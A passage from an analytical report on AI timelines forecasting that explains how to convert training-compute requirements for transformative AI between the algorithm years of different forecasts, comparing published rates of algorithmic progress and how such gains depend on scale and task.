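The rescaled figure is harder to date, because the scaling holds 10^25 FLOP fixed, and that was roughly the size of the largest training run up to 2023. Epoch AI also lowered the probability of small requirements because a run of this size had not produced TAI. The fixed point is thus in 2023 FLOP, while the distribution is in 2022 FLOP. A forecaster who wants the result in another year's FLOP should rescale first and convert afterwards, because the opposite order would also shrink the conversion by two sevenths. For a one-year conversion of 0.4 OOM, the difference is about 0.1 OOM, which is negligible next to the other uncertainties.

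### Lower estimates from 2023 and 2025

Barnett's own distribution is lower than the published one. When a critic objected that the published distribution was too high because it assumed training by imitation of humans, he replied that his own centred on about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about 3 OOM. He had moved the published distribution down a few OOM because it was an upper bound. His figure is almost the same as the rescaled central value of the Direct Approach, but it does not independently support that value, because both start from the same bound and make the same kind of correction.

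His label is more reliable than the one in Epoch AI's footnote because he distinguished the two years in the same discussion, estimating that one 2023 FLOP is worth about two 2022 FLOP. To compare his figure with Davidson's model, he entered 10^33 FLOP, which allows one OOM for the step from TAI to full automation. He noted that the model uses 2022 FLOP, whereas his figure was in 2023 FLOP. Converting the 10^33 to 2022 FLOP at his own rate would have given 2 × 10^33.

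Davidson's model also has an aggressive setting with a median of about 10^31 FLOP, five OOM below his own median. He used a requirement of this size as a scenario, to show how much faster the final stage of automation would be if AGI were easier to build. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* labels this requirement as FLOP with 2020 algorithms, while Epoch AI gives the unit of the aggressive setting as 2022 FLOP. Davidson also found it hard to make the stage from 20% to full automation last more than ten years unless AGI would have taken at least 10^38 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

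John Crox's 2025 review of the model lowers the requirement to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. He worked backwards from the share of AI research that he thought 2024 systems could automate. The base year is almost certainly 2022, because Crox defines effective FLOP relative to 2022 algorithms, adjusts his estimates for later models to that year, and enters the result in the field labelled "FLOP with 2022 algorithms". He keeps Davidson's target. In a conservative scenario, where 2024 systems can do less and the remaining tasks are harder, he raises the requirement to 10^35 FLOP.

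The size of his revision depends on the base year of Davidson's figure. If both numbers are in 2022 FLOP, the drop from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 is 3.7 OOM. If Davidson's number is in 2020 FLOP, as its origin suggests, part of the drop is a change of unit, and the real revision is about 3.5 OOM at the slow rate of progress or 2.8 OOM at the fast one.

### A requirement as an adjustable input

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, also has a compute requirement. Its parameter T is the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform essentially all tasks in the economy. The model uses Davidson's idea of a gap, so automation stays at its initial level until effective compute comes within a chosen number of orders of magnitude of T. Automation then rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute until every task is automatable at T.

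To compare a value of T with the other requirements, a reader needs to know the year in which the model sets software efficiency to 1. The size of the gap doesn't depend on the base year, for the same reason as in Davidson's model.

T differs from the other requirements in two ways, even after a conversion. First, *GATE* does not separate cognitive from manual work, so "essentially all tasks" covers more than Davidson's AGI does. Second, *GATE* increases the size of the largest training run to account for the extra computation a system can use while it works, then compares the result with T. Developers can therefore reach T with a training run smaller than T if they use more computation each time they run the system. In the three older forecasts, the requirement is the size of the training run itself.

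### The estimates before conversion

The table gives each requirement in its original unit, with the calculated values for Cotra and the Direct Approach. "Implied base year" is the year that fits the evidence behind the requirement or the formulas that use it. The central figures range from 10^31 to 10^36 FLOP, but they mix two targets and three base years, and one is an upper bound.

| Estimate | Target | Requirement (FLOP) | Spread | Stated base year | Implied base year |
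|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | TAI | about 10^35, from her weights | medians from 10^28 to 10^41, with 10% above the evolution hypothesis | 2020 | 2020 |
| Davidson, main estimate | AGI | 10^36 | as Cotra's, by his account | 2020 in the report, 2022 on the website | 2020 from the evidence, 2022 in the simulation |
| Davidson's model, aggressive setting | AGI | about 10^31 | a scenario | 2020 in his post, 2022 in Epoch AI's | 2022 in the simulation |
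| Barnett's first statement of the Direct Approach | TAI | 10^30 to 10^35 | hard upper bound of 10^40 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Direct Approach, upper bound | TAI | about 5 × 10^34, from central values | standard deviation of about 7 OOM | 2023 | 2022 |
| Direct Approach, rescaled | TAI | about 10^32 | standard deviation of about 5 OOM | 2023 | 2022, with a fixed point from 2023 |
| Barnett's own view | TAI | 10^32 | standard deviation of about 3 OOM | 2023 | 2023 |
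| Crox's revision of Davidson | AGI | 2 × 10^32 | 10^35 in the conservative scenario | 2022 | 2022 |

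## How the rate of algorithmic progress sets the conversion factor

To express a requirement in another year's FLOP, a reader needs to know how fast algorithms improved between the two years. If R_a is the requirement with the algorithms of year a, the requirement with the algorithms of year b is

```
R_b = R_a / 10^(g × (b − a))
```

Here g is the rate of algorithmic progress in OOM per year, and the power of ten is the conversion factor. At g = 0.4, three years of progress equal 1.2 OOM, a factor of about 16, so a requirement of 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms becomes 6.3 × 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. When b is earlier than a, the exponent is negative and the requirement rises, so 10^34 FLOP with 2023 algorithms becomes 1.6 × 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

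Few sources state g directly. Most give a halving time or a yearly multiple:

```
g = 0.301 / halving time in years
g = log10(yearly multiple)
```

The 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. A halving time of eight months is two-thirds of a year, which gives g = 0.45, or 2.8 times a year. Percentages are easy to misread. An improvement of 200% a year, for example, is a tripling. Davidson's percentages are continuous growth rates, so software growing at 31% improves by a factor of e^0.31, or 1.36, in a year. Multiplying a continuous rate by 0.434 gives g, here 0.13.

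### The rates that the forecasters assumed

Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's experiment with image-recognition networks. They fitted a trend to six networks from 2012 to 2019, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months. The excerpt of Cotra's report reprinted by Astral Codex Ten gives two other comparisons. The time commercial software took to solve mixed integer programs, a type of optimization problem, halved about every 13 months on fixed hardware between 1996 and 2017. Grace's 2013 survey of six fields, whose results Cotra knew second-hand, was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

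Cotra then assumed a slower rate, with the compute requirement halving every two to three years. Researchers can work directly on a well-defined benchmark such as image recognition, but nobody has trained a transformative model, so its compute requirement can only fall as a by-product of other work. Such a model might also need vision, language and motor control, so halving its compute would require progress on all three. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way.

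Davidson followed her with a halving time of 2.5 years, which he called conservative because most measurements in particular fields gave one to two years. He uses faster rates elsewhere in the same report. When he argues that superintelligence would probably follow AGI within a year, he puts the current doubling time of software at roughly one year. His example of a 2025 FLOP worth ten from 2020 implies a doubling every 18 months, whereas a doubling every 2.5 years would make it worth only four. So he deliberately assumed slower progress for AGI than he thought algorithms in general had been making.

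The rate in his model also changes over time. Each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces about 1.25 doublings of software quality. He expects spending to grow at about 25% a year once investors recognize what AI is worth, so software quality would double every 2.2 years until AI begins to automate the research. The doubling time to attribute to him for a conversion between 2020 and 2023 is still 2.5 years.

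The Direct Approach took its rate from computer vision. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model, similar to a scaling law, to the performance of vision systems, and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months, much faster than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. Epoch AI states the nine-month figure as 0.4 OOM a year, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* criticizes Hernandez and Brown's method because its result depends heavily on the chosen level of performance. Old networks can reach an easy level with a moderate amount of extra compute but might need almost any amount to reach a hard one, so the new algorithms can seem to contribute anywhere from little to nearly everything.

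Epoch AI's forecasting model multiplies the rate of progress in vision by a "domain transfer multiplier", which represents how much faster or slower progress towards TAI might be. The multiplier's values come from an internal poll, with a median of about 0.66 and an 80% interval from about 0.36 to 1.24. Like Cotra, Epoch AI's staff expected progress towards TAI to be slower than progress in vision, but they expected a smaller difference than Cotra did.

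The forecast's main text and appendix also use different baseline rates. The main text uses 0.4 OOM a year, while the appendix draws the rate from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.156 (an 80% interval of 0.35 to 0.75). An earlier staff poll had the same interval, and Epoch AI reports replacing it with the vision estimate in July 2023, so the appendix probably kept the old numbers by mistake. After the transfer multiplier, the main text implies about 0.27 OOM a year (a halving every 14 months) and the appendix about 0.37 (every ten months).

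### Measuring language models

Vision is an indirect guide to forecasts that extrapolate from language models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, measured progress in language modelling itself. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard test sets, two of them drawn from Wikipedia, and fitted a version of the scaling law in which parameters and data become more effective each year:

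```
N_eff = N × e^(n × (Y − Y0))
D_eff = D × e^(d × (Y − Y0))
```

Y is the model's publication date, Y0 is the base year, and n and d are the rates at which parameter efficiency and data efficiency improve. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates add. If parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency doubled every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

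Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this model by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. When they pooled the ten best versions, the median was 7.8 months and the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months. The central rate is slightly faster than the one for vision, so the slower progress predicted in the poll did not occur in language modelling. Progress may still be slower for TAI, because predicting text is another narrow, measurable task of the kind that made Cotra cautious.

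The main statistical difficulty is that training runs grew while algorithms improved. A recent model is usually both larger and better designed than an old one, so it is hard to tell how much of its performance comes from size and how much from design. The fit implies that better algorithms alone reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues did not observe a reduction of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

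Parker Whitfill raised the more damaging objection that the fit wrongly assumes all developers at a given date had equally good algorithms and data. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by Anson Ho, correcting for this could make the rate up to nine times slower. A ninefold slowdown would reduce the rate from 0.43 OOM a year to about 0.05, or 1.1 times a year.

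A conversion from 2020 to 2023 also assumes that progress in those three years was typical of the whole period. Ho and colleagues tested several dates for a change of pace and found a marked speed-up around 2017 and only slight ones at the others, though they could not have detected a small change with their data. If the average rate is wrong for 2020 to 2023, it is more likely to be too low than too high.

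### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Experiments can separate the effects of algorithms and compute more cleanly than a statistical fit can. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. They also trained transformers and LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, their results give a 3,360-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year.

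Gundlach and colleagues compare this total with the 22,000 from the 2024 study, but that figure starts in 2014, so the yearly rates, 2.1 and about 2.8, are easier to compare. The lower rate leaves out better data and techniques applied after pre-training, so it is a low estimate of overall software progress. Much of it also comes from the switch to transformers, which happened before 2020, though in these experiments the benefit of switching grows with compute. Epoch AI points out that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP to scales up to five OOM larger.

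Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, returned to statistics but replaced text prediction with a broad measure of ability. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, C, and related it to training compute, F:

```
C = k × ln(F) + b
```

In this model, k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To estimate k separately from b, Ho and colleagues compared models within each of three LLaMA families from Meta, because the models in a family share one training recipe but differ in size. Their estimates of k averaged 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so a year of progress in algorithms and data raised capability by as much as using about six times as much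 compute.

This result depends on very few models. Using only the LLaMA family gives a rate of 5 times a year, LLaMA 2 gives 4 and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. The period is also different, since the notable models they list all date from 2023 or later. They found that capabilities had improved almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as before. This speed-up began several months before the rise of reasoning models, but Ho and colleagues think those models probably explain why progress after September 2024 was slightly faster than the earlier trend. A rate measured largely over these later years is probably too high for 2020 to 2023.

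*The Price of Progress* (2025), also by Gundlach and colleagues, gives another figure of about 3 times a year, but for the efficiency of running models rather than training them. It divides the fall in the price of using open models of a given quality by the fall in hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, points out this distinction and attributes most of the gain to small models trained on the output of large ones. The figure matches the 2024 estimate for training only by coincidence, so it should not count as independent support for a conversion factor.

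The essay estimates that improvements to the core training algorithm, excluding the transformer itself and the better split between model size and data, have amounted to less than a factor of ten since 2018. That is about 30% a year, close to what Cotra and Davidson assumed. Better data adds to this. As a check, the essay uses nanochat, a small open model that matches the GPT-2 of 2019 at about one six-hundredth of the cost. The essay's guess is that better learning algorithms contributed a factor of 5 and better data a factor of 8, with the rest coming from cheaper hardware and more efficient use of chips. Together, algorithms and data give a factor of 40 over seven years, or 1.7 times a year, the rate Hernandez and Brown found for images.

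*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) also supports a large role for data. It finds that improvements in open training data from 2019 to 2025 contributed more than improvements in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model. This complicates converting Cotra's requirement, because her hypothetical 2020 researchers already have whatever data they need. If that includes data as well filtered as today's, only the part of g that comes from algorithms should reduce her requirement. Barnett and Besiroglu's requirement is based on a scaling law for one particular dataset, so for their estimate better data counts as an improvement on the base year.

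Ho's 2026 review puts current software progress, including techniques applied after pre-training, at a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The published estimates it covers range from factors of 1.1 to 300 a year, including their error bars. Ho finds the central figure hard to believe over long periods, because it would make the algorithms and data behind DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2. He also makes a simpler comparison between GPT-3, from 2020, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, which took about as much compute to train but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. He infers progress of a factor of 2 to 5 a year from how MMLU scores rise with compute.

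Reports published in 2026 use different rates. *From AGI to ASI* uses 3 times a year but also notes the estimate of 6. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study and gives 2 to 6, which matches the 95% interval of the 2024 estimate for language models. *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, quotes 3 to 60.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

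MIRI's figure of 60 measures how quickly developers can match a result that someone else has already achieved. If the first model to reach a certain score took 10^25 FLOP to train, and another developer reaches the same score two years later with 10^23, the hundredfold saving is catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the amount by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a score that no model has reached before.

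MIRI combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks published by Artificial Analysis. For each capability level, MIRI fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope implies that the compute needed to reach a given level falls 16-fold a year. An average with weights chosen by judgement gives 1.76 orders of magnitude, or about 60-fold a year, a halving every two months. MIRI forecasts a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

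Catching up can take much less compute than leading because the follower can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT and took about 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Followers can also tune their models to benchmarks that the leaders have made prominent, and some readers of MIRI's analysis thought that this had inflated the result.

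They also objected that later models are more likely to have been trained in reasoning. The reply was that such training counts as progress, just as the transformer did. That is fair if the aim is to measure all improvement, but less so for converting training compute, because a reasoning model may reach the score partly by using more computation on each answer. The saving in training compute then overstates the gain.

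The developer of the first transformative model will have no transformative model to distil, so frontier progress is the better basis for converting a TAI requirement. The estimate of 6× a year comes closer to measuring frontier progress than MIRI's does, because Ho and colleagues left out distilled models and looked at those that set new records. When they looked at the models with the best algorithms for their date, whatever their capability, the rate rose to 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×. Catch-up progress isn't always fast, however. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time also measures catch-up progress, since AlexNet's performance was seven years old by 2019.

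### The conversion from 2020 to 2023

The table applies the formula to the longest interval between the base years of the three forecasts.

| Source of the rate | What it describes | Rate as stated | g (OOM a year) | Factor, 2020 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, and the middle of Cotra's range | Assumption for AGI or TAI | halving in 2.5 years | 0.12 | 2.3 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | halving in 16 months | 0.23 | 4.8 |
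| Gundlach and colleagues | Language-model pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times a year | 0.32 | 9 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Computer vision | 0.4 OOM a year | 0.40 | 16 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language-model pre-training, 2012–2023 | halving in about 8 months | 0.45 | 23 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models on benchmarks | 6 times a year | 0.78 | 216 |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025 | 16 times a year | 1.20 | about 4,100 |

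With the transfer multiplier, the Direct Approach's conversion factor is about 6 using the rate of algorithmic progress in its main text and 12 using the rate in its appendix. MIRI's weighted average would give a factor of 216,000.

The factors in the table span more than three orders of magnitude, but they are not equally relevant. MIRI's rate measures the wrong kind of progress for this purpose and covers a period that begins only in 2023. The rate of 6 times a year measures roughly the right kind, but it is also based mostly on later models. The two studies of language-model pre-training use data that include 2020 to 2023 and give factors of 9 and 23. The comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b gives anything from 8 to 125. A halving time of eight months, which gives a factor of 23, is a reasonable central choice. It may be too high, mainly because of Whitfill's objection, or too low,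 mainly because it omits post-training techniques.

### How the uncertainty grows

An error in g has a larger effect the further apart the two years are, because the formula multiplies g by the number of years. The 95% interval of the 2024 language-model study corresponds to a g between 0.25 and 0.80:

| Interval | Factor at 14.3 months | Factor at 8.4 months | Factor at 4.5 months | Width of the range |
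|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.8 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 0.55 OOM |
| 3 years | 5.7 | 20 | 256 | 1.65 OOM |
| 6 years | 33 | 380 | 66,000 | 3.3 OOM |
| 10 years | 340 | 20,000 | 10^8 | 5.5 OOM |

The width grows in proportion to the interval because the uncertainty is about the average rate of progress, which applies to every year. If the average were known and progress only varied randomly from year to year, good and bad years would partly cancel, and the width would grow with the square root of the interval, to about 0.95 OOM after three years. The table uses the faster, proportional growth because nobody knows the average precisely.

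A common base year close to those of the original forecasts is preferable because longer conversions add more uncertainty. Converting everything to 2022 requires steps of at most two years, whereas converting to 2026 would add up to 3.3 orders of magnitude of uncertainty to each figure from 2020.

Averaging conversion factors is misleading for a similar reason. Suppose a forecaster thinks the lowest and highest rates in the table are equally likely. The mean of the two three-year factors is about 130 because the fast case dominates it, while the factor at the midpoint of the two rates is only 38. It is better to average g or to carry the whole distribution through the calculation.

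### Whose rate to use

There is a good argument for converting each requirement at its author's own rate. Cotra and Davidson chose a slow rate because they thought progress towards TAI would lag behind progress on benchmarks. Dividing Cotra's 2020 requirement by about 2.3 gives the compute she would have expected TAI to take with 2023 algorithms, while dividing it by 23 combines her view of the difficulty with someone else's measurement of progress. Each forecaster's rate was also used to calculate the arrival date, so changing the rate changes the date.

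But if each forecast is converted at its own rate, the comparison depends on which base year the reader picks. For example, suppose two hypothetical forecasts both state 10^35 FLOP. Forecast A uses 2020 algorithms and assumes algorithmic progress of 0.12 OOM a year, as Davidson does. Forecast B uses 2022 algorithms and assumes 0.37 OOM a year, as the appendix of the Direct Approach does.

| Common year | Forecast A | Forecast B | B compared with A |
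|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10^35.0 | 10^35.7 | 0.7 OOM higher |
| 2022 | 10^34.8 | 10^35.0 | 0.2 OOM higher |
| 2030 | 10^33.8 | 10^32.0 | 1.8 OOM lower |

Forecast B has the higher requirement in 2020 and the lower one in 2030, though neither forecaster has changed any assumption. The order reverses because the choice of base year changes how much of their disagreement about future progress the comparison includes. If both forecasts use a rate of 0.45, B is 0.9 OOM higher in every year.

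Using a shared rate is also more like an ordinary unit conversion. Economists who compare a price from 2020 with one from 2023 use measured inflation for both, even if the people who recorded the prices expected a different rate. The progress between 2020 and 2023 has already happened, and what Cotra predicted about it doesn't affect how much a 2023 FLOP can do. An error in the shared rate cancels completely when comparing two forecasts with the same base year, such as Cotra's and Davidson's, and affects other comparisons only over the two or three years between their base years.

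The weak point of this argument is the comparison with inflation, because statistical agencies measure prices directly, whereas nobody has measured the rate of algorithmic progress for TAI. The available rates come from text prediction, images and benchmarks. This matters less for the Direct Approach, which defines its requirement by how well a model predicts text. But a reader who accepts Cotra's reasons for expecting slower progress could reasonably argue for a lower shared rate.

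It is therefore better to compare requirements using a single rate, with a halving time of eight months as the central case. A halving time of 2.5 years is a suitable low case and sixfold progress a year a suitable high case, since this range covers both Cotra's cautious estimate and the faster progress seen in recent frontier models. Reproducing a forecaster's arrival date calls for that forecaster's own rate.

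## Why one conversion factor may not fit all scales and tasks

The conversion formula divides every requirement by the same number, whether the requirement is 10^25 or 10^35 FLOP and regardless of what the system has to learn. But researchers have measured algorithmic progress on training runs roughly ten orders of magnitude smaller than Cotra's median requirement, and on tasks such as predicting text. If new methods reduce compute by a larger factor at large scales than at small ones, or on benchmarks than on the work that would make AI transformative, the same conversion factor won't be right for every requirement.

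### How a gain grows with scale

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match its performance. When the logarithm of excess loss (the loss minus E, the part no model can remove) is plotted against the logarithm of compute, each method gives a falling line. The gain is the same at every scale if the two lines are parallel, and it grows with compute if the new method's line is steeper.

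Suppose excess loss falls as C^(−a) under the old method and as C^(−b) under the new one, with b larger than a, and that the methods perform equally well at C0. A run of C FLOP with the new method then matches an old run of C_old FLOP when

```
(C_old / C0)^(−a) = (C / C0)^(−b)
```

Solving for C_old and dividing by C gives

```
gain = C_old / C = (C / C0)^(b/a − 1)
```

With b/a = 1.1 and C0 = 10^20 FLOP, the gain is 2.5 at 10^24 FLOP and 25 at 10^34 FLOP. A ratio of 1.1 is a modest change, because the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted imply an exponent of about 0.154, and the better method would need an exponent of about 0.169.

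In this formula C is the compute of the new run. Someone converting a forecast starts from the old requirement, R, and for that purpose the gain is (R / C0)^(1 − a/b). The same example then gives:

| Requirement, old method (FLOP) | Gain | Requirement, new method (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2.3 | 4.3 × 10^23 |
| 10^28 | 5.3 | 1.9 × 10^27 |
| 10^32 | 12 | 8.1 × 10^30 |
| 10^35 | 23 | 4.3 × 10^33 |
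| 10^41 | 81 | 1.2 × 10^39 |

A forecaster who measured the gain at 10^24 FLOP and applied it to a requirement of 10^35 FLOP would get 4.3 × 10^34, which is ten times too high. This conversion also lowers large requirements by more OOM than small ones, so it narrows a distribution, which a constant factor would not do. The medians of Cotra's hypotheses run from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, and their range would shrink from 13 OOM to 11.8.

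### Which innovations depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether real innovations behave like this. They removed innovations one at a time from a small transformer. Moving normalization (a step that keeps a network's numbers in a workable range) earlier in each layer gave the largest saving, a factor of 1.87. A newer optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, saved a factor of 1.67, a better way of representing word order 1.44, and a newer activation function 1.17. Different schedules for the size of the adjustments made less than a 5% difference.

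When Gundlach and colleagues restored four older components at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the separately measured savings would give 3.55. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. A conversion factor built by multiplying separately measured gains is therefore likely to be too high.

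They then trained three families of models at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters: modern transformers, transformers with the older components, and LSTMs. The exponents were 0.093, 0.089 and 0.067, respectively. For modern transformers against LSTMs, b/a is about 1.39, so the gain does grow with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach the harder target of 2.5.

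The two kinds of transformer have nearly the same exponent, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the changes between them as independent of scale. That is reasonable over the range they tested, but the small difference in exponents can matter over twenty OOM. The ratio of the exponents is 0.093/0.089, or 1.045, and if it held from 10^15 to 10^35 FLOP, the gain would grow about sevenfold, from 1.33 to nearly 10.

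Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable training run of 2023, the total gain of 3,360 since 2012 breaks down as follows:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| 2022 correction to the split between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |

The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the total. Most of the factor of 2.6 comes from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network to process each token. Gundlach and colleagues took a factor of 2 for these designs from other studies. At 10^16 FLOP, all the innovations together might give a factor of only about 20.

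Of the two scale-dependent changes, only the 2022 correction falls between the forecasts' base years. Gundlach and colleagues' formula for it gives a gain by a factor of about 7 at 10^23 FLOP and more than three million at 10^35. The second figure applies only if developers follow the old rule for another twelve OOM without noticing that it is wrong. No team with that much compute would do this, so it does not make sense to divide Cotra's requirement by that figure.

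### Rising compute or passing time

The conversion table gives rates of progress per year, but Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of this progress may come from rising compute. The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year over the period, so developers kept gaining efficiency from an algorithmic change they had already made.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* illustrates this with a hypothetical example. Suppose transformers beat LSTMs by some factor at the scale of 2018 and by ten times that factor at the scale of 2025. Even if nobody improved the transformer in between, algorithms would seem to have become ten times better when measured against LSTMs.

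*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 analysis by the research organisation Forethought, estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the historical path of compute but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP, with doubling times of about 7 and 13 months respectively. The first total exceeds 3,360 because it comes from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, which extrapolated to the compute of 2025, as *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes. Even at the constant scale, nearly all the progress came from the switch to transformers. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up from the same research group, found that algorithms improved about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed.

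One reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* doubted that the 2024 study of language models had confused compute with time, because the study's data include many models of different sizes and dates. If later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size, the fit should show no progress. The reader conceded that the fit separates size from date poorly. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Sevilla, Epoch AI's director and a co-author of the study, called scale dependence "the bane of my existence" and said the study's assumption of equal gains at every scale was "arguably unrealistic".

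### The reference method

When an efficiency gain depends on scale, its measured size also depends on the older method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. But the same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so their efficiency doesn't grow at all by that comparison.

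For a conversion from 2020 to 2023, the old method should be a transformer, since developers of large language models had already switched by 2020. The factor of 352 then drops out, and Gundlach and colleagues' accounting leaves 3.7 × 2.6, or about 10, for all the changes since 2017. Their average rate of 2.1-fold a year gives a similar factor, 9, for the three years. The match is a coincidence, because the average spreads the benefit of the switch to transformers over the whole period from 2012 to 2023. A forecaster who assumes that researchers in 2020 would have found the better split between model size and data also drops the factor of 3.7, which leaves at most 2.6. None of these figures includes better data or post-training.

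### How firm the evidence is

The direction of the scale effect is better established than its size. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight older chips, and their total gain of 3,360 depends heavily on the difference between the two exponents. Making that difference 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the curves matched to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, would put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how to tune them.

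A usable value of b/a has to come from methods trained and tested under the same conditions, not from exponents in separate studies. Gundlach and colleagues obtained an exponent of 0.093 for their modern transformer, while Hoffmann and colleagues obtained 0.154 for theirs, using different data and a different tokenizer. The ratio of these two exponents is 1.65, which is larger than the ratio between transformer and LSTM exponents within one experiment.

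In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho raises a second difficulty besides the length of the extrapolation, which is that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. An advantage that grows only with compute doesn't explain this, and Ho thinks better data is the likelier cause. Others pointed out that the experiments omitted some innovations, including newer optimizers and methods for handling long texts. A co-author replied that the researchers deliberately covered only the period up to the first half of 2023, to match the study whose results they were trying to explain.

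Forethought thinks the experiments may understate the scale effect. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a constant factor of 2, but two later studies found that it grows with compute. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. They disagree about how fast the gain grows, and a conversion to 10^35 FLOP would need that rate.

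### How much depends on the task

The scale effect implies that a harder target should show a larger gain, because reaching it takes more compute. The comparison between transformers and LSTMs fits this, with a gain of 7.9 at the easier loss and 29 at the harder one. Results from real benchmarks fit less well. In its account of Hernandez and Brown's work on image recognition, OpenAI reports that efficiency doubled at almost the same rate for an easier and a harder target, every 16 months at the level of AlexNet and every 17 months at the level of ResNet-50, a much stronger network.

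For language models, Ho and colleagues checked their 2025 estimate by sorting models into bands of capability and finding later models in each band that used less compute. The central estimate was a tenfold reduction a year, but individual estimates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold. MIRI's analysis gives about 30,000-fold a year for one of its capability levels. Each of these rates depends on a handful of models, so the spread reflects scarce data more than differences in difficulty. Data are also scarce for single benchmarks. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* compares Chinchilla with Qwen-14B, which was released 18 months later and scored within about a percentage point of it on MMLU using 2.3 times less compute. The post reports finding no other usable pair.

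The gain more clearly depends on which abilities a test covers. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer model designs by a factor of 3.7. But models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than those trained on an older, smaller dataset of web pages. Patel and Han suspect that papers and code did little to help models answer general questions in English. They expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would have given very different numbers.

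Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes a similar point about Llama 2 and the newer Qwen3. Qwen3's developers trained it on large amounts of mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, and it does far better on benchmarks. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages and probably contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008. Losing that information matters little, but the example shows that some of the measured gain comes from moving training effort towards the tasks that benchmarks measure.

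The gain carries over if the work that defines TAI resembles those tasks, but it may be much smaller if that work involves abilities for which developers have no good data or tests. Cotra reduced her estimate of the rate of progress for roughly this reason. Ho considers the problem real but modest, because models generalize somewhat beyond the benchmarks.

### Five kinds of progress

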